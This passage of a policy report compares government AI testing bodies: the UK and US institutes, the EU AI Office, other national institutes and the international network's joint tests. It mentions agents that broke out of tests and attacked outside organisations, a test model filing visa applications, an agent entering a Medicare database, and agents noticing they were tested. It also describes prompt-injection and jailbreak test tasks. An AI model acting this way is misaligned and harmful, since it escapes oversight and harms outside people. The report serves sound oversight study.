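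Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to work with ARIA on research into verification, which means checking claims about how companies have developed and tested their AI. AISI would help choose the projects and lend its technical teams. ARIA has five times as much money as AISI, but the plan would draw on the same hundred or so people. AISI already funds research, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it should not become a research funder.

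There is a less obvious conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to be an honest broker between countries, but also say that building the industry on Inspect would give British firms a "distinct advantage". A foreign institute may be less willing to adopt AISI's methods if it suspects that they favour British firms. Keeping Inspect free and open to everyone, as it is now, would reduce both that suspicion and the advantage.

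The government could sensibly begin with the parts that need the least of AISI's time. Maintaining Inspect already helps AISI's own testers, and a small group with its own budget could write the requirements for critical infrastructure. Another organisation should help individual companies become trusted providers, perhaps with money from the government's existing £11 million fund for innovation in AI assurance.

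## How does the American centre work?

The American centre, CAISI, is part of NIST, a standards agency that does not regulate anyone. NIST publishes guidelines on cybersecurity, for example, but a private company can ignore them unless a contract or another agency makes them compulsory.

This made NIST a suitable place for the institute in 2023. Nobody had a settled way to measure what a frontier model could do, and measurement is NIST's speciality. Companies also faced little risk in sharing models with an agency that couldn't punish them. The institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. By May 2026 it also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

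NIST also does related work that CAISI can draw on. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If developers can't see the data beforehand, they can't train their models on the answers.

The main drawback of placing CAISI in NIST was that it limited the centre's influence. CAISI's head sits below the director of NIST, who sits below the commerce secretary, and much of the debate over frontier models happens in the White House. Transformer also points out that the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. That could make it an awkward place for people whose job is to report problems with successful American products.

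### Three names and one list of tasks

The centre began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that the new name left out the word "safety". Lutnick complained about censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

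On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the order covers websites, reports and other non-statutory documents and does not change existing laws. It also keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough to include spam filters.

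By 24 November, NIST was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name is very probably based on the September order. Lutnick had chosen the old name, so it could be changed without Congress. In late November the centre's web page still used both abbreviations.

The tasks have changed much less than the names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, gives it six:

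- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.
- Assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition.
- Look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems.
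- Work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and the White House science office, on evaluations.
- Represent American interests abroad, including by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The 2025 list begins in almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI", according to the copy published by SSTI, an organisation that promotes technology-based economic development.

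CAISI's recent work fits the list. It has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISI's November request for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks.

The wording of CAISI's mandate narrows it considerably. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so other bodies must handle classified testing. It also has to focus on "demonstrable" risks, and the page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This focus is a reasonable way to keep a small staff from chasing every conceivable danger, but it is poorly suited to recursive self-improvement, since AISI has warned that clear evidence of self-improvement may arrive only once the process is under way.

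CAISI has to oppose foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome, which could cause trouble with AISI and the other institutes it works with on evaluation methods. If CAISI tells a foreign government that a test is unreliable, that government may reasonably wonder whether this is a scientific judgement or a trade position.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more tasks, from recruiting frontier AI experts to monitoring AI continuously. IFP estimated the cost of these tasks. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting of the plan and oversees it, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). The plan could recommend work for CAISI, but only Congress could appropriate new money for it.

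### A small budget, partly borrowed

According to Transformer, CAISI's budget of about $15 million for 2026 combines $10 million from Congress with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. When the loan runs out, CAISI's budget will fall to $10 million a year unless Congress replaces the money.

By Transformer's count, AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI and more than three times as many staff. If that comparison refers to AISI's 100 or so technical staff, CAISI has roughly 30 people. On these figures, AISI has nearly twice as much money per person, which matters because one long test can use a great deal of computing power.

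The safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI has about 30 people, who can't attack every major model as thoroughly as a much larger team can, particularly when they also have to write guidelines and assess Chinese models. CAISI may also have reported problems that the companies didn't list. The gap doesn't mean that CAISI's testers are worse. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and its attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 was impressive.

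CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall, who took over after the White House removed his predecessor within days, resigned in July 2026 after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman would run the centre for the time being while also directing NIST.

### Who decides under Executive Order 14409?

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a way of finding and examining models with advanced cyber capabilities. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, divides this work among them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks.

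| Decision | Who makes it | Who gets consulted |
|---|---|---|
| How the classified benchmark works | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | The White House chief of staff's office, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| When a model counts as a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Pentagon |
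| How the voluntary framework works | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with AI developers | The same offices as for the benchmark |
| Which trusted partners get early access | Developers and the government together | Nobody specified |

The order does not mention CAISI. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has a consulting role in designing the benchmark, but the order does not list NIST among those the NSA director consults about covered models.

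The order is not entirely clear about what the NSA director decides. It directs the departments to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model, then assigns "such a determination" to the director. That could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model meets it, or both. It probably means both, but a developer in a dispute would want clearer text.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insider leaks.

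If a company plans to give a covered model to banks and power companies on 1 September, the framework lets the government start testing it on 2 August at the earliest. The public release comes later, so the government may have the model for more than 30 days before the public does. But 30 days is the maximum before the 1 September release, and a company that offered only two days would also comply with the order.

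OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June followed roughly this sequence, before the framework was due. Officials had evidently started working this way without waiting for the details.

Section 3 ends with an assurance to the industry that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Ten days after the signing, Lutnick used one of those powers, export controls, against Mythos and Fable.

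### What moved to the NSA

Before June, CAISI was the obvious federal body to judge how dangerous a new model was. Executive Order 14409 gave the most important of those judgements, at least for cyber capability, to the NSA.

This makes sense because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so it knows which attacks are new and which its adversaries can already carry out. It also has the people and buildings to handle secrets, while CAISI's evaluations are unclassified. If a benchmark were public, attackers would learn what the government considers dangerous, and developers could train on its questions.

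The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent help with biological weapons would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under its voluntary agreements, but the 30-day arrangement wouldn't apply. If the government thinks early access is worth having for cyber-attacks, it seems no less important for a possible pandemic.

The Congressional Research Service raises several practical problems. The order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear who should do the technical work of building a benchmark. Major developers could decline to take part, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would also make those systems a more attractive target for spies and criminals.

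The NSA also has an AI Security Center. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days after the order, directs defence, energy and intelligence leaders to work with industry through that centre to secure data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing and research. The centre is therefore a potential rival to CAISI for the companies' attention, and it has far more influence in government.

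Transformer reported in mid-2026 that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was working on. That would make sense, because the NSA can use help from people who regularly test general-purpose models. But CAISI's role would depend on an invitation, so it could end when the officials who invited it leave.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026),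 an Associated Press story in Fortune. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. None of these six members works for the Commerce Department.

The Force grew out of a voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in late September. The companies made commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The Force's job is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such an organisation would resemble the body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July, and the objection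 to letting companies fund their own examiner would apply to it too.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes three pieces of work:

- The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".
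- Michael will build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.
- Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

The reporting system is the most useful addition because CAISI learns mainly from tests it arranges with developers, and a company may discover something alarming about a model months before any test. The Force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, is the kind of event a government would want to hear about quickly.

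The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. A company might comply anyway, having seen what happened to Fable, but it can't know how quickly it has to report or what counts as an incident until someone puts that in writing.

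The Force also makes the system more crowded. Suppose a company's new model finds a flaw in banking software and, during an internal test, uses it to break into a real bank. The company might take the model to the NSA to find out whether it is covered, and to CAISI for unclassified testing. It would report the break-in through Michael's system and the flaw to the new cyber clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads. Clayton and Cairncross's group might then ask whether the company had kept to the accord. CAISI is officially the industry's primary point of contact for testing, but the company in this example would also deal with at least four other offices.

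Unlike CAISI, a task force that reports to the president could sort this out. The Force's leaders all have other demanding jobs, so they will need technical staff, and CAISI is an obvious source. Federal hiring rules are one of CAISI's problems, and Kupor could help it recruit. Much will depend on whether the Force uses CAISI as its technical staff or builds a separate group.

### Putting the mandate into law

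CAISI's mandate rests on decisions by the president and the commerce secretary, which their successors can reverse more easily than they could undo a statute. Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and Lutnick renamed the institute less than five months later.

Congress has worked on two main proposals. The narrower one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and order a study of whether it should leave NIST and gain more money or authority. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted, would move CAISI out of NIST immediately and have it license private auditors.

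| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's location | NIST, pending the study | Elsewhere in the Commerce Department |
| CAISI's main new job | None | Licensing and overseeing independent auditors |
| Developers' duty | None | Have a licensed auditor |
| Money for CAISI | $20 million | $100 million |
| Latest reported stage | The House Science Committee worked on the text in late June 2026 | Still a discussion draft in July 2026 |

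Some lawmakers wanted the AI Security and Innovation Act to provide much more money, but a House rule capped the amount at $20 million, which is $5 million more than CAISI has in 2026. At IFP's estimate of about $351,000 per person, the increase would pay for around 14 people if none of it went on computing. CAISI would still have less than a quarter of the $84 million that IFP thinks its full list of tasks would cost. Stability may be the more important gain, because a good researcher has more reason to join a centre that the next commerce secretary can't abolish alone.

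The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million, which would put its funding slightly above AISI's. The draft would also require a frontier developer to use an auditor, which it calls an "independent verification organization", but the developer wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

If an auditor reported that a model's safeguards against biological misuse were weak and the developer released the model unchanged, the developer would break no rule in the draft. But it would have a document on file showing that it knew about the weakness, which could be very expensive if someone sued. CAISI's power would lie in deciding who may audit. It could take away the licence of an auditor that kept approving weak safeguards to please its clients.

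Outside auditors could do more testing than CAISI could do itself, and the government wouldn't have to hire them. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient so that they are hired again, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008. CAISI would have to repeat some of the audits to catch this, so it would still need first-rate testers of its own.

The draft's biggest political problem was a provision, largely unrelated to CAISI, that would override state AI laws. Most Democrats thought it was too broad, and Transformer reported that this had left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. That Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will have to be reintroduced.

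Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI to a different department. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could probably solve CAISI's problem with secure computing. The Pentagon knows more about military uses, and the State Department about diplomacy. But companies might be warier of lending models to the Pentagon, and any move would interrupt testing while the staff settled in.

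A statute, a better department and $100 million would not make anyone listen to CAISI, and the NSA and the White House could still make the important decisions without it. Congress could deal with this fairly cheaply by requiring any official who designates or restricts a model to get CAISI's written assessment first, and to explain in writing any decision to depart from it. The official would still make the final decision, and in an emergency could act first and get the assessment within a few days.

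## What have other governments chosen?

Neither CAISI nor AISI can make anyone act on its tests. The European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, also employs technical staff who evaluate models, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers and take models off the market.

### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. All developers of these models must document them. The most capable models count as having "systemic risk", and their developers must also assess and reduce the dangers, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The 100,000-chip training run described earlier would use thirty times that many.

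Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news service, lists the AI Office's powers by article of the Act:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and, where necessary, demand access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a problem.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over particular incidents.

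So far the Office has mostly asked companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found the earlier supervision "very cooperative" and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. The Office has also opened a complaints tool, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be the most valuable, because an employee may know about a dangerous internal model long before any tester does.

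The EU AI Office, unlike AISI, can require companies to answer its questions. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about agents that had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations that summer. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report, says the Office did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

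Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

The hardest legal question is whether the Act applies at all, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October. If the experts are right, even a regulator with all these powers can do little about a company's most capable model while the company uses it only internally. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament,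 has complained that the EU learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post.

The Office is also slow. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, so a formal investigation would begin at least four months later, about as long as AISI estimated cyber time horizons take to double. The US government acted against Fable within about a day of Amazon's warning. But a company in Europe knows which article it may have broken and how large the fine can be.

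### Who does the EU's testing?

The European Commission lists six units in the AI Office. One handles regulation and compliance, another handles AI safety, and the other four deal with robotics, innovation, health and the social benefits of AI, which is why a fairly large office has few testers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the safety unit at 36 people. Both figures are less than half the number of AISI's technical staff.

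The AI Office also had trouble finding leaders. Its safety unit had no head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The post of lead scientific adviser was still empty then, but Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, has since filled it (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

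The unit attracted some good people early on, including researchers from Google and AISI. But Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts to advise on evaluation methods and on which models carry systemic risk. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) gives their terms as two years. The panel can help improve test plans, but the office still needs staff to run the tests.

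### Institutes that can only advise

The national institutes below have no power to order a developer to do anything. They differ mainly in whose staff do the work.

**Japan's** institute coordinates among the several ministries with a stake in AI. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry, and officials from across the government sit on its steering council. The institute can write a single guide to testing so that companies don't get a different one from each ministry, but many officials have to agree. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and contains no penalties, so the institute has to rely on persuasion.

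**South Korea** has given its institute a firmer legal basis than AISI or CAISI, which both rest on decisions by ministers or officials. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute by name. The institute belongs to ETRI, a government-funded electronics research centre, while the science ministry enforces the law, so Korea has separated the monitor from the regulator within one statute. Enforcement is mild, since the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

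**Singapore** gave the job to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, which has become one of the most active institutes on testing methods. Its July 2026 paper for the international network covers how evaluators should test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. This speciality suits a country that mostly buys its AI. A bank's chatbot may leak customers' details because of the databases the bank connected it to, even if the model passed every laboratory test.

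**Canada** announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in November 2024. The institute, whose name is also abbreviated to CAISI, is part of the federal innovation department and works largely through two research organisations, the National Research Council and CIFAR. In its paper for the network, the institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods as fully as possible, but withhold details of successful jailbreaks and test questions about weapons or hacking.

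**France** created INESIA in early 2025 as a federation of the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government centre that studies digital platforms, without creating a new legal body. France could begin quickly with experienced staff, but they still have their old jobs and bosses. This may be why INESIA's paper for the network covers what evaluators should do when time, computing power and expertise are short. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, they should first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They should then run tests that need few resources, and test more thoroughly only if those find something.

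**India** also announced its institute in early 2025, as a hub that assigns projects to universities and other partners. The institute can draw on a large pool of researchers, but it is harder for it to test a new model urgently because those researchers work for other organizations.

**Australia** announced its institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million, and placed it in the industry department. It had already been testing models with other countries for a year. Its researchers for the 2025 joint tests included some from Data61, the national science agency's digital arm (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). A year after announcing the institute, the government decided that advice was not enough and proposed an AI safety regulator and new requirements, after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare database (So, *Federal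 government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026). The institute could supply such a regulator with test results and remain a separate body, as in Korea.

**China's** counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Its members are existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. It represents Chinese AI safety research abroad and has no authority over companies. The Chinese government regulates AI through other bodies, mainly the Cyberspace Administration, so the association's powers don't indicate how strictly China controls AI.

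| Body | Host | Legal basis | Main functions | Powers over developers | Money or staff, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | Evaluates models, enforces the Act, promotes AI | Can demand information and access, order changes, withdraw models and impose fines | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (2026) |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | Coordinates ministries, writes guides | None | – |
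| South Korea | ETRI | AI Basic Act | Tests models, does research | None (the science ministry enforces the Act) | – |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government decision | Develops testing methods and tools | None | – |
| Canada | Innovation department | Government decision | Does and funds research | None | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| France | Four existing public bodies | Government decision | Pools their evaluation work | None | – |
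| India | A hub under the IT ministry | Government decision | Assigns research to partners | None | – |
| Australia | Industry department | Government decision | Tests models, advises ministers | None (a regulator is proposed) | A$29.9 million (2025) |
| China | Association of research bodies | None of its own | Links researchers, represents China abroad | None | – |

### The international network

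The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. India and China are not members.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government, which became the network's coordinator at the same time, explained the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The members dropped "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had from theirs. The new name describes the network's work more accurately, because its joint tests were always more about methods than about whether any particular model was safe.

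The network can agree on testing methods, compare results and publish guidance, but it can't require a company to provide a model, or a member to follow the guidance or share a secret finding. The AI Office can demand access to a model in Europe, but membership of the network doesn't entitle Kenya or Canada to see what the Office learns.

### Three joint tests

Between October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public sets of questions about mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Their experts met every week and recorded choices that are often missing from published scores, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long they could be. They also used two different testing programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The International Network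 of AI Safety Institutes said these records let members discuss how differences in method affect the results. Institutes that get different scores for the same model have to know whether the model or their settings caused the difference before they can brief a minister.

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether safeguards hold in languages other than English. Singapore's institute ran tests on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese and Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, and attempts to jailbreak the models. Another model graded the answers, and people who knew each language graded them again.

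Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The language experts also noticed that in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they noticed that the models avoided blunt refusals, which would sound rude. An automatic grader that looks for a clear "no" could easily get both cases wrong.

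The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The report, by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describes three kinds of task for the fraud and leak tests:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse.
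- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent opens contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent should ignore it.
- The user asks for something risky without realising it. For example, the agent has to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. It should leave that tweet out or ask.

The tools were all simulated, so an agent that tried to send someone's money to a thief moved no real money. AISI's cyber test a year later, with open internet access, had no such protection. But simulated tools can be unconvincing, and some agents noticed that they were in a test.

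The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average across languages and the smaller one 23%. These figures are alarming but hard to interpret, because an agent could fail by doing something harmful, by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. An incompetent agent can therefore look unsafe on this measure even if it never helps a criminal.

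The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Each model tried 156 tasks once in each language. If a model's true pass rate were 46% in every language, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12 percentage points between the best and worst of the nine languages. The larger model's gap was about 24 points, from 33% to 57%, so language probably mattered. But the translators also had to translate parts of the software tools, and their mistakes sometimes made a tool fail, so some of the gap may reflect translation quality rather than the model's safety.

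The most useful finding was how often the graders disagreed with people. Two further models graded whether each agent had behaved safely, and people checked the results. The better grader disagreed with people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. Disagreement was most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient. In one task, they failed to flag as malicious a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. An institute that uses a model for grading, as AISI does for its cheapest tests, should have people check samples in every language that matters to it.

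Seah and colleagues state that the exercise was mainly about methods, and they do not name the models, so a minister can't use the pass rates to decide which model is safe to buy. The tests are also more than a year old, which makes the pass rates weak evidence about frontier models in late 2026.

The network had published no further joint exercise by November 2026, but smaller groups have continued testing. In 2026, Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise by testing agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as setting up a new employee, to see when they leak data even when no one attacks them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to problems the network had noticed in how agents handle sensitive data. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Two institutes can probably agree on a test much faster than ten, and they can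 share secrets more easily. The whole network is better suited to slower work such as guidance.

### Who ran the tests?

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to identify which institutes designed the tests and which ran the models.

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Among the other members, Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises. France and South Korea ran variations in the third exercise, and South Korea found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, with one exception. The EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed. It is odd that the member with the strongest legal powers had so little say in the design, though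 its safety unit had no head at the time.

Kenya was in the opposite position. In the second exercise, its staff graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks, using its own scoring instruments. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over the test's content but not the means to repeat the test.

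They also examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that control over the design alone never gave a team more than partial independence. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The evidence from the network is also hard to interpret. Like Kenya, Canada ran no models in the published exercises, even though it is rich, and we can't tell from the records whether either country wanted to. An institute might be willing to let Singapore do the computing if it trusted the results and could check them.

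Still, the concern is reasonable. If Singapore's institute stopped testing models in Kiswahili, Kenya would need its own access to models and computing power to find out whether next year's models were any safer.

### What does a country without frontier developers gain?

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, and few of these countries could persuade a developer to give them access to an unreleased model. They could save money by relying on what AISI, CAISI and the AI Office publish.

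For some risks, relying on another institute's tests is a good plan. If a model can help someone plan a cyber-attack in London, it can probably help someone do the same in Nairobi. A second institute that repeated the whole test would learn little, and few small countries have AISI's access to secret knowledge about weapons. Developers are also unlikely to prepare special versions of every new model for fifty governments.

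Other results don't transfer. A British test in English can't show whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili, or whether an agent recognises a scam that is common in Kenya but unknown in Britain. Foreign institutes have little reason to test for these problems, and when they do, their automatic graders may be least reliable in languages like Kiswahili. The joint tests covered Hindi and Telugu, which hundreds of millions of people speak, but the network had no Indian institute.

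Relying on others is also risky because they may withhold a secret or embarrassing result, or lose their own access, as AISI did for 17 days in 2026. They may also have commercial interests. A government with a few people who can rerun part of a test is much harder to mislead. It can also ask better questions when a company offers to sell it a chatbot for hospitals.

Much of this work is cheap. If an institute repeated the fraud and leak tests in its own language on two models, it would have 312 transcripts to grade. At 15 minutes each, one person would need 78 hours, or about two weeks. Having three people grade every transcript, to catch mistakes and borderline cases, would take about six weeks of work in total. Translating the tasks and tools would take longer, but the institute could reuse them. The computing is also affordable, particularly for open-weight models. Adan and colleagues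 mention that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan team, needed only about 20 hours on advanced chips for one of its speech recognition studies.

Keeping the work going is harder. All 12 African projects depended on grants, free credits from technology companies or other temporary resources. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no public record shows that it has its own computing power. Adan and colleagues recommend that everyone who joins a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of it. This would require little from the leading institutes and help them notice sooner when their graders fail in a language they don't speak.

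Singapore shows that a small country can gain influence by doing work that other institutes need, without having a frontier developer or legal power over one. It led part of both 2025 exercises, wrote the instructions that other institutes followed and gave away the software.

A country like Kenya probably does best with a small permanent institute that has its own computing budget. It can test AI systems in the languages and uses that nobody else will cover, starting with those its government is about to buy. It should seek agreements to receive the larger institutes' findings on biological weapons and advanced hacking, ideally before a model comes out. Neighbours that share a language could share an institute, since a Kiswahili test is as useful in Tanzania as in Kenya.

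## Should access to models be voluntary or required by law?

A country that relies on a larger institute's findings also depends on that institute's access to models. Developers can withdraw AISI's access at any time, and in September 2026 the White House showed that a foreign government could interrupt it too.

### Five kinds of access

| Kind of access | What evaluators get | What it lets them find out | What they can still miss |
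|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The product that customers get | How the model behaves in public, and whether jailbreaks work | What it could do without its safeguards |
| Safeguards removed | A version with some or all defences switched off | The capability underneath, and how much each defence adds | How hard it would be for an attacker to reach that capability |
| Model internals | The model's parameters, internal activity or training data | Signs of deception, and what further training could bring out | A good deal, because methods for reading a model's internals are immature |
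| Unreleased internal models | Models that only the company's staff use | What is coming, and how far AI is speeding up the company's research | How customers will use the model |
| Incident reports | The company's account of what went wrong | Failures that no tester thought to look for | Anything the company hasn't noticed |

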